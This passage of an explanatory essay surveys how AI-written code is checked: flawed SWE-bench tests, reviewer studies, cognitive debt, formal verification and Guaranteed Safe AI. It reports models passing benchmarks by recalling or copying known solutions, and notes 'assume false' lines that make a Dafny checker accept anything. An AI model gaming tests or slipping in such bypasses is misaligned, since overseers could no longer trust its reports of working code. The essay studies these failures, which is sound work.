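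Many bad tests got through anyway. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the problem description didn't specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

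The 59.4% applies only to the audit's sample of 138 frequently failed problems. Models often fail a problem because its test is broken, so such a sample is bound to contain many broken tests. The audit found 82 problems with broken tests, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the 362 it left out.

One of these problems asks for a tool in the Python project pylint to read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which their tests import by name. A solution that reads type hints correctly but gives the function another name fails before the tests start. In another problem, from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers one fault in a function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault and failed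 because of the other two.

Passing these tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's chain of thought shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. Its passing code is therefore very weak evidence that it could have solved the problem from the description alone.

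OpenAI recommended that people switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decisions, and this review found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this second review found 249 broken tasks. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of all 731 tasks, but neither review covered the tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

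*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, describes an independent audit of the whole set. The audit found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

Some SWE-bench Pro tests had the opposite fault and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers selected this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, solving every sound task would give only 70%, so models must have passed a good number of broken ones. Lax tests may account for part of this, and so may copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

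OpenAI thinks the tests are strict because developers write them to check the particular change they have just made, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. "All tests pass" is therefore informative to a reviewer only if they also know who wrote the tests and what they were for.

### Checks in the middle of a run

An assertion inside the program checks a condition that every correct run will satisfy. It doesn't need an expected answer for each input, as a test of the final output does, so it can work on inputs whose answers nobody knows. In the bumper car program, `assert yellow >= 0` would stop the run with 9,318,738 red cars. An assertion also helps locate a fault, as the one between sorting and merging does in the interval program.

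Assertions can find mistakes that don't affect the final answer. Leng and colleagues give an example in which a model uses the wrong measurement for one medical rule, skips another rule, doesn't check the units for a third, and still arrives at the right score. A test of the score would pass, even though the skipped rule might add points for the next patient. An assertion that the program has evaluated as many rules as it listed would fail on the first patient. Such an assertion would also help in training, since a model rewarded only for right answers will learn from this flawed reasoning as if it were sound.

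In the bakery program, a useful assertion would be:

```python
assert left >= baked - sold
```

Returned loaves can't reduce the stock, so at least 68 must be left, and the wrong answer of 62 fails. The weaker condition that `left` is between 0 and `baked` would accept both 62 and 74. But a model that mistakenly subtracts returned loaves has no basis for writing the stronger condition. Like the expected output of a test, that condition has to come from someone who understands the problem. A baker who doesn't know Python could state it in a sentence without calculating any totals.

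## Why can code be exact and still opaque to its reviewers?

A programming language fixes what each line of a program does, but a person has to work it out and may get it wrong. Programmers often test whether a whole number is a power of two with the line `x & (x - 1) == 0`, or something close to it. The symbol `&` compares two numbers in binary and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. In binary, 8 is 1000 and 7 is 0111, so they share no 1s and the result is 0. For 12, which is 1100, and 11, which is 1011, the first 1 is shared, so the result isn't 0.

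In Python, for whole numbers from 0 upwards, the line is true for every power of two. It's also true for 0, because 0 has no 1s in binary.

The expression `x & (x - 1) == 0` means different things in Python and C. Python applies `&` before `==`, but C applies `==` first, so it evaluates `x & ((x - 1) == 0)`. The comparison gives 1 if x is 1, and 0 otherwise. C counts any non-zero value as true, so the whole expression is true only when x is 1. A C program that used it to check that a table's size is a power of two would wrongly reject 8.

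Both languages define operator precedence exactly, but a reviewer who misremembers it will be confident of the wrong answer. Even a reviewer who knows every rule can't tell whether 0 should pass, because that depends on what x is for.

The same trap caused real faults in 2026. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how Anthropic's model Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig into Rust. (Sumner wrote the first version of Bun and now works at Anthropic, which owns it.) The translation broke 19 things that are known to have worked before. Most of these faults came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them in simplified form:

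```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected)            // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)    // Rust
```

The Zig program always runs `insertStale`, which adds a file to a list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development. The Rust compiler removes the second line from release builds, including the call that adds the file. This broke page refreshing in some cases, although debug builds still worked.

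### What a reader can't see in the line

Sometimes a line of code depends on state that a reviewer can't see in it. In one bug in the Zig version of Bun, Bun saved the memory address of some data and then sent the data over the network. Between those steps, Bun might have to convert a value, which could run JavaScript code supplied by a programmer. That code could detach the memory that held the data. The sending code was correct as long as the memory stayed attached, but a reviewer couldn't tell from that code that anything might detach it.

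Concurrency, where several parts of a system run at once, adds another difficulty because the result can depend on the order of their steps. Widder and Moreira's *Towards a Solution for Cognitive Debt* uses the example of cash machines that share accounts. Suppose Alice has $100 and two machines each receive a request to withdraw $80 from her account. If both check her balance before either receives an update from the other, both pay out, and the account ends at −$60. The code for one machine can look sensible. To find the fault, a reviewer has to imagine the two runs overlapping, and two runs of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

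The code for a single feature may also be spread over distant parts of a program. In *What You See Is What It Does*, Meng and Jackson (2025) looked at three versions of the same blogging application. None had a separate module for marking articles as favourites. The programmers had put this feature in the code for articles, the code for users or, in one version, both. A reviewer who wants to know what the "favourite" button does must first find all the code that affects it.

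Other faults are visible only to someone who knows what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function that decides when an aircraft needs maintenance. By convention, maintenance is due when either the flying hours or the number of flight cycles reaches a limit. The test version required both, which also looks reasonable. Claude found all five textbook faults in a first set of functions on every run. But AI reviewers caught faults that broke conventions like the maintenance rule between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. The tests were tiny and had no human reviewers, but a person who knows nothing about aircraft maintenance has no obvious advantage over the models.

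People can also write code deliberately so that reviewers will misread it.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how much automatic tools can help reviewers. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "returns every list in sorted order". For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

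Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P, ignores its result, and then sorts the list it was given. If P eventually stops, the new program sorts every list. If P runs forever, the new program never returns anything. Checking the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such checker can exist.

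The theorem is about all programs at once, so it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program sorts correctly. It doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the name `insert_stale` appears in it. It also doesn't cover whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input, which anyone can answer by running it. A checker can stay reliable by leaving some programs undecided, as CPAchecker did with 247 programs in the NLForge test.

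So reviewers shouldn't expect a tool that answers every question about every program, but they can send back a program that neither they nor their tools can follow. Most of the difficulty people have in practice has little to do with the theorem. For example, people misread the power-of-two test even though a machine can evaluate it in an instant.

### How many planted faults do people find?

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured how well people find faults in code they wrote themselves, code they produced with a language model, and code they had never seen. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They solved one alone and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third.

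The experimenters then planted faults in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus or shifting a limit by one. They planted four in each program a participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. The participants didn't know while programming that faults would be planted, but they knew they were looking for faults when they searched.

| | Own code | Code made with a model | Unseen code |
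|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Someone reviewing a model's finished design is in much the same position as the participants given code they hadn't seen before. Those participants missed a third of the faults, even though the code was a single short method, they had the task description, and they knew something was wrong. Reviewers of real software usually have more code to read and don't know whether it contains a fault.

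The gap between the first two columns is harder to interpret because it may exaggerate how well authors can review their own work. Participants said they noticed 59.3% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% of those they found in code made with the model. Memory helps someone notice a change made ten minutes ago, but not a mistake that was there from the start.

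The participants wrote their programs faster with the model, in about 14.5 minutes instead of 24.7. Ten of them admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially. One said they considered the work done once the tests passed and left any problems for later.

Reviewers who can't easily judge the code may go by who wrote it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained two or four faults. The experimenters randomly labeled the code as the work of a junior or a very senior engineer, and as written with or without AI. The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label didn't. The seniority labels were unrelated to the code's quality, though an author's seniority can be useful information about real code.

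*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements as they read Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before AI assistants were common, but some participants saw parts of it labelled as the output of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI. The label led them to spend more time on the code but not to scrutinize it differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most reported lower initial trust in AI-written changes than in human-written ones, but described much the same range of checks for both. This suggests that distrust alone doesn't give reviewers a better way to check.

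### When there is more code than people can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests with AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared program, which colleagues can review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks the company's 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

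By the last month, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. These averages cover the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, and the increase includes the effects of company-wide changes. When He and colleagues compared developers who had taken up AI with others at the company in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. They couldn't assign AI use at random, so even this estimate is uncertain.

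Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, since there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People were doing more reviewing than before, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 at the end. If the percentages apply to the same periods, the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

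Too few people were available to review code, but those who did don't seem to have given AI-written changes less scrutiny than others. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) similarly found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code.

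The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that such measures miss many defects and the cost of maintaining the code later.

Public projects show a similar pattern, though less clearly. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that did happen. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, human review rates were typically lower for AI-written changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain most of it.

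The translation of Bun is an extreme case. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and the rewrite took 11 days. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, one person would need about 2,000 hours to read it, or roughly a year of full-time work.

No one read all of the translated code. Sumner read through the translation guide and monitored the output, and two other instances of Claude reviewed each translated file. These reviewers were told to look for mistakes and saw only the changes, not the reasoning of the instance that wrote them. In one case they found code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a block of memory while another library was still using it. The translated program also had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on each operating system.

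Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version, and that the team has fixed all 19 known faults introduced by the translation. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, a sign that the new version was already running on a great many computers.

But a translation is an unusually favourable case, because the old program defines what the new one should do. The tests had been written for the old program, so the model that translated it didn't have to supply its own standard of correctness. A reviewer of a new design has no old program to compare it with.

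### Cognitive debt

Code that works may still be hard to change. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students who built a product quickly but got stuck in week eight of the course, when simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain how the parts were supposed to work together.

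Storey calls this *cognitive debt*, meaning the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. The name follows the older term "technical debt", for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Technical debt is in the code, while cognitive debt is in the people, so well-written code can come with a lot of it. (Storey treats missing records of goals and reasons as a separate "intent debt".)

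*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines the term a little differently, as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. By this definition, a team has no debt on code it will never need to touch. Practitioners in the study described gaps that surfaced when someone had to change or explain the code.

Storey accepts that developers have always worked with code they only partly understood, but she argues that people who write code themselves, even badly, learn something about it. If a model writes the code, they may accept it without learning much, and may not notice what they don't understand until something breaks.

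The experiments so far are small, and their results are mixed. Oertel and colleagues review several. In one, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library, and those with AI assistance scored lower on a later quiz. In another, 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent remembered less about their code and its purpose than those who used a chatbot. A third study, with 21 people, found no major difference in comprehension with or without AI. None of these studies followed a team for long enough to test Storey's claim about shared understanding.

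Storey recommends sessions in which developers explain code they didn't write, and sometimes rebuilding a feature to understand it again. She warns against having a model write the explanations as well, since a team could then have plenty of documentation that nobody has absorbed.

The Bun translation may have avoided much of this debt. Sumner had Claude follow the old Zig code closely, instead of writing more natural Rust, so that the team could still maintain the program. A developer who knew a Zig file should be able to recognize its Rust version, even without having read the new code before.

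### Does anyone need to read the code?

Some developers think people should stop reviewing code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." On this view, human review is the bottleneck, and effort should go into defining and testing what the software must do.

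This is reasonable where the tests are good and independent of the model that wrote the code. It's much less convincing for the aircraft maintenance rule, since someone who didn't know the convention would probably write a test that required both limits. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* also found that people used reviews to ask how things worked and to pass on knowledge, while over 95% of AI agents' comments were about improving code or detecting defects. A team that gives up human review would need another way to share that knowledge and get those questions answered.

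A counterargument is that machine-written code can be very readable and that people have learned from it. In FunSearch, a system Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, a language model proposes many versions of a short function, a computer runs and scores them, and the best ones go back into the prompt as examples. One task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three positions in each direction, such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

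For a related problem, the researchers read one of the winning programs and noticed that it relied on a symmetry they hadn't asked for. They then searched only for solutions with that symmetry and got a better result than the program had. A bare list of points would have been just as easy to check, but the symmetry would have been much harder to spot.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method to longer programs. Google used it to find a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, and preferred this rule to a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method. This result is a large table of coefficients that anyone can verify by algebra, but reading the table gives little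 idea why 48 multiplications are enough.

In the cases where people learned something, the programs were short, a clear score showed they were worth studying, and experts had time to study them. A reviewer with dozens of ordinary pull requests has none of these advantages.

### Concepts and synchronizations

Meng and Jackson think programmers could make ordinary software easier to read by dividing it up differently. They build a program from *concepts*, each of which does one job that a user would recognize, such as storing passwords or keeping profiles. A concept has its own data and actions, and its code can't call or refer to another concept.

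Separate rules called *synchronizations* connect the concepts. Each rule lists some actions that must have happened, any conditions on the data, and the actions that should follow. In plain words, the rule that stores a new user's password is:

```
when   someone has sent a request to register, with password P
and    the User concept has registered them as user U
then   the Password concept stores P for U
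```

Concepts can affect one another only through these rules, so a reviewer can look for the rules that mention registration to see what it triggers. The running program also records every action, with the rule that caused it and the request it belongs to.

The researchers tried this on RealWorld, a specification for a small blogging application that programmers have implemented more than 100 times to compare tools. They wrote one version of the server by hand and had a language model generate another. For each concept, the model wrote a specification from a brief prompt and then the code, almost always succeeding on the first attempt. The synchronizations took more work. The standard tests revealed only some of the missing rules. For example, none of them checked that only a comment's author could delete it, and the researchers discovered the need for that rule through their own tests.

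A fault in the application's registration process shows both the strength and the limits of the method. After someone tried to register with an unacceptable password, retrying with a good one also failed because the username was already taken. The researchers used the record of actions to find the rules involved and gave them to a language model, which detected that the program created the user before checking the password. The repair added two rules and changed one, and the rest of the registration process worked as before.

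The record made the fault easy to trace once someone had noticed it. But a reviewer could have read each original rule and found nothing wrong, because the fault lay in the order the rules took effect. Meng and Jackson acknowledge that splitting behaviour into so many small rules makes it harder to see a whole series of actions at a glance. They haven't yet compared their version systematically with the others, or tested whether reviewers find more faults in it.

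## What does a formal specification settle, and what does it leave to trust?

A reviewer who can't follow a program may still be able to read a short statement of what it must achieve, and a machine can then check that the program achieves it. The standard form of such a statement is the *Hoare triple*, `{P} C {Q}`, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. If the precondition `P` holds before the code `C` runs, and `C` finishes, then the postcondition `Q` holds afterwards. Code that never finishes satisfies every triple, so verification usually also requires a proof that the code finishes.

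### Proving a loop

Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give a small example in Dafny that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to `n`. Here is a version with some names changed:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  total := 0;
  var k := 0;
  while k < n
    invariant 0 <= k <= n
    invariant total == k * (k + 1) / 2
  {
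    k := k + 1;
    total := total + k;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. A proof has to cover every `n`, so it relies on *loop invariants* instead of following the loop pass by pass. These are conditions that hold before the first pass and after each pass.

Dafny checks the second invariant at three points. At the start, `k` and `total` are both 0, and 0 × 1 / 2 is 0. If `total` equals `k(k + 1)/2` before a pass, the pass adds `k + 1` to it, which gives `(k + 1)(k + 2)/2`, the same formula for the new `k`. The loop ends when `k` is no longer less than `n`. By the first invariant, `k` never exceeds `n`, so the two are then equal and the second invariant is the postcondition. The loop must end because `n - k` shrinks by one on every pass.

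If someone deleted the first invariant, the program would work exactly as before, but Dafny would reject it. Dafny could prove only that `k` is at least `n` at the end, which isn't enough to establish the postcondition. So a rejection may mean that the program is wrong or only that the proof is incomplete.

### Solvers, proof assistants and model checkers

Dafny turns each of these checks into a formula for the solver Z3. For the middle check, Z3 looks for values of `k`, `total` and `n` that satisfy the invariants before a pass and break them after it. If Z3 proves that no such values exist, the check passes. If it finds some, they may indicate a fault. If it runs out of time, the check is undecided.

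With a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a language model writes the proof, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each inference.

Postconditions suit programs that finish, but the pump controller in the earlier water tank example should run for years. Engineers describe such systems in *temporal logic*, which adds words for time:

```
G (level_high -> F pumps_off)
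```

`G` means "at every moment from now on" and `F` means "now or at some later moment". The formula requires that whenever the level is high, the pumps are off then or later. A program called a model checker looks for a run that breaks the formula by searching the states that a model of the controller can reach. In such a run, the level gets high and the pumps then stay on forever.

The formula has only one reading, and a controller that waits a year before stopping the pumps satisfies it. An engineer who wants them off within 4 seconds has to write that deadline in. The formula also doesn't settle whether `level_high` refers to the mean level or the minimum.

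### Why richer logics need more help

The more a logic can express, the less a machine can do unaided. In propositional logic, a machine can decide whether a formula is always true by trying every combination of true and false, though 30 statements already give over a billion combinations. A machine can also decide any statement about whole numbers that uses only addition and comparison. Once formulas can multiply variables by each other, no procedure can decide them all. The invariant in `Sum` multiplies `k` by `k + 1`, so Z3 has to use methods that work on simple cases like this one but aren't guaranteed to work in general.

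Lean's logic is rich enough for most of mathematics. Nobody can fully automate the search for proofs in it, but checking a finished proof is mechanical.

The difference may show in how well language models perform. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a benchmark of over 12,000 programming problems in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and Lean. Lean was the hardest when the benchmark came out, with a pass rate of 27%. Yet leading systems prove more than 90% of the olympiad-level statements in miniF2F, a mathematics benchmark that includes Lean versions, so Lean can't fully explain the low pass rate. Letting solvers handle the routine parts of a Lean proof seems to help. *WybeCoder* (2026), which does this, reports a rise from 15% to 55% on the benchmark Verina at small budgets.

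### The specification, the checker and the machine

A verifier will pass a wrong program if the specification is too weak, as in the sorting example, and sometimes there is hardly any specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports using Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler then turns into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for a set of simple coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Dafny had proved that these programs stop and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, but it had proved nothing about whether their answers are right. The original method never asked the model for postconditions, so the mistake is to read its acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

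Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which makes every program's postcondition refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. The most likely cause is a weak specification, though a fault in the translation to Rust could also make a verified program fail.

A specification can also be correct but omit a requirement that matters. Breen and colleagues had an agent write verified solutions to 75 easy competition problems, then translated them into Python and ran the competition's tests. None of the 75 gave a wrong answer, but 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory, because the specifications set no limits on either. Part of the slowness came from the translation.

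Users must also trust the checker. Lean's kernel is small, but a Dafny user relies on Z3, the program that generates formulas for Z3, and the compiler. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) describes proofs that a formula generator and a compiler are correct for a part of Dafny that includes loops and arrays.

Verification languages also include features that bypass the checker. In Dafny, the line `assume false` makes anything after it provable, since everything follows from a contradiction. Breen and colleagues reject files that contain such lines and use a second model to look for subtler tricks. Ye and colleagues let Lean proofs depend only on axioms from an approved list.

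Finally, the proof assumes that integers have no upper limit, as in Dafny. If someone copied `Sum` into a language whose integers stop at 2,147,483,647, it would overflow when `n` reached 65,536, because the total would be 2,147,516,416.

### Three old objections

Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about these limits long before language models. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by discussing its proof, simplifying it and using the result elsewhere. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs, because those proofs are long and dull.

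Such proofs are tedious to read, and those for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are about eight times as long as its code. But a machine now checks the inferences, so people can concentrate on the checker and the statements proved, which still need the kind of scrutiny that De Millo and his co-authors described. The objection has held up better for programs that change, because even a small edit to a program can force heavy editing of its proof.

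Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof relates a program to a model of the world, but no proof relates that model to the world. He gave the example of an American early-warning system that reported a Soviet missile attack in 1960 when its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the software met its specification wouldn't have prevented the false alarm, because the designers had not considered the moon.

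The usual reply is that engineers always work from models, and a formal model at least puts its assumptions where people can test them. That's a fair reason to prefer formal models to informal ones, but it doesn't help with an assumption that nobody noticed making, as happened with the moon.

James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argued that mathematics can prove things about an abstract machine, but only experience can show how a real computer behaves, because it is a physical object. Defenders of verification replied that they had never claimed otherwise, and that their results hold *if* the hardware works as described. Researchers have since extended proofs closer to the hardware. The Dafny compiler mentioned above produces code for a second verified compiler, which translates it to machine code. A user of that part of Dafny no longer has to trust either translation,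 but still has to trust the chip.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious case for formal media, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, includes a model of the world in the design. The systems it describes have three parts: a *world model* that predicts what an AI system's outputs would do, a *safety specification* that defines acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that shows the outputs meet the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

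Dalrymple's earlier plan, the Open Agency Architecture, shows how this might work with an AI system that nobody trusts. People would first write a scientific model that other people can understand, and agree on formal limits that no outcome may cross. The AI system would then search for a way of acting, together with a proof that it stays within those limits. People would use it only if the proof passed. (Dalrymple has since replaced the plan with a research programme called Safeguarded AI.)

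Formal proofs are attractive because users can check them without knowing why the system proposed what it did. The system may have misunderstood its task or be trying to deceive its users, and a chain of thought might hide either problem, but neither affects whether the proof passes.

Dalrymple answers the objection that nobody can write down everything people care about by arguing that the limits need only rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, much as laws do. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) takes up Smith's point, arguing that most of the threats that matter involve things like biology and human behaviour, which are too complex to model precisely and whose starting conditions nobody could measure well enough. The Open Agency Architecture deals with uncertainty by using ranges of probabilities and requiring the proof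 to hold across the whole range. But a range wide enough to contain the truth may be too wide for any useful plan to pass.

A capable search makes this harder, since a system that tries millions of plans will tend to find any that pass only because the model is wrong. Dalrymple guessed that good science leaves few such gaps, but his guess is an intuition about physics and is much harder to believe of biology. The approach is much more convincing for a beam or a pump controller, where engineers already have tested models.

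### Checking an AI system's own steps

A less ambitious use of logic is to check the steps a model has already written. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) has a model translate each step of a chain of thought into first-order logic, then uses Z3 to test whether the step follows from what came before.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step is "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". Z3 can't derive this from his year of birth alone, because it has no rule relating age to year of birth. The model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. Z3 can then derive the step, and the premise goes on a list for people to inspect.

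The paper claims that "Charlie is at most 15" would contradict this premise, but both can be true, since someone aged 14 is at most 15 and at most 18. By the method's definitions, the step would instead be "ungrounded", meaning nothing supports it.

| Question set | Chains that passed | Right answers among those | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
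| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Most chains failed, usually on an ungrounded step. A pass is good evidence of a correct answer to a logic puzzle but adds only three points for a biomedical question. When the model revised its reasoning in response to the errors, the pass rates rose to about 60%, 33% and 25%. Its arguments were better supported, but its answers were much the same and its overall accuracy barely changed.

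A model supplies both the translation and the premises, so Feng and colleagues accept that passing the check doesn't guarantee that the prose is right. *LogicTrack* (2026) runs a similar check after each step, while the model is still reasoning. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to reason by writing programs for Z3, but they too warn that a successful run doesn't show that the program represents the question correctly.

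*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an AI agent's explanations of code. A model turns each explanation into facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "the value of `x` at line 12 flows to `y` at line 40". A logic program then tests whether these facts support the agent's conclusion. The agent explained 20 real bugs five times each, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed 18 of the 88 when the model extracted facts once, and 36 when it extracted them five times. Those 36 explanations covered 13 of the 20 bugs. The checker confirmed no invalid explanations.

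In the second test, the agent judged whether two pieces of code do the same thing, for 20 pairs. It was wrong about eight, and the checker caught six of these mistakes. In one of them, the agent had assumed from their names that `has_value` and `IsEmpty` must be opposites, while the checker treated them as unrelated. This caution also meant that the checker confirmed only three of the eight pairs that really were equivalent. Those three confirmations are better evidence that the checker works than the six mistakes it caught, because a checker that always answered "different" would have caught the same six. In both tests, Sistla and colleagues left open whether the extracted facts are true of the code.

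### What formality costs models

The training data of language models contains far less formal text than ordinary code. A GitHub search by Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files and 120,000 Dafny files.

Requiring a model to write formal proofs can make its reasoning worse. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to follow its prose reasoning with a complete Lean proof. The model earned its reward on only 13.77% of one set of logic questions and 4.35% of a harder one. Its answers were less accurate and its reasoning less sound than those of a model trained to reason in prose alone. The few proofs that passed were mostly a single command telling Lean to simplify the statement. Such a proof establishes the conclusion but tells a reader almost nothing about the reasoning.

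Proofs about several functions at once are harder still. In *Local Success Does Not Compose*, the source of the fall from over 58% to 3.69% mentioned earlier, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) chained two to five functions together, removed the preconditions and postconditions, and asked 13 models to restore them. This is difficult because each function must guarantee everything the next one requires. If the first guarantees only a sorted list and the second requires a sorted list with no duplicates, the proof fails, even though each contract looks sensible alone.

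Most of the models scored well below 3.69%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best over eight attempts with 7%, scored 3.67% in one attempt, and most of the others scored less than 1%. The comparison with 58% also involves more than a change in the number of functions, because one of the single-function benchmarks supplied the contracts and asked only for invariants and assertions. In the conference version of the paper, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a larger set of programs and report an even lower figure for the chained ones, with the best model at 2% over eight attempts.

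Newer systems do much better when they can try again. The agent built by Breen and colleagues reads Dafny's error messages and revises its program up to 20 times. It solved 56.4% of 250 competition problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 11.6% with a single attempt. Ye and colleagues tested agents on 43 multi-module Lean projects. The best agent wrote all the code and proved every specification in 27 of them, and there were ten that no agent completed.

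So proofs that span many functions are now within reach, but in both of these tests people had set the specifications beforehand. Vempaty and colleagues quote a 5.51% success rate for GPT-5.5 on VeriContest, where it had to go all the way from a problem description to a verified Rust program. Even the specifications people had set beforehand weren't always right. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet or that the reference code was wrong, and this exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed.

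### Two olympiads and 722 manuscripts

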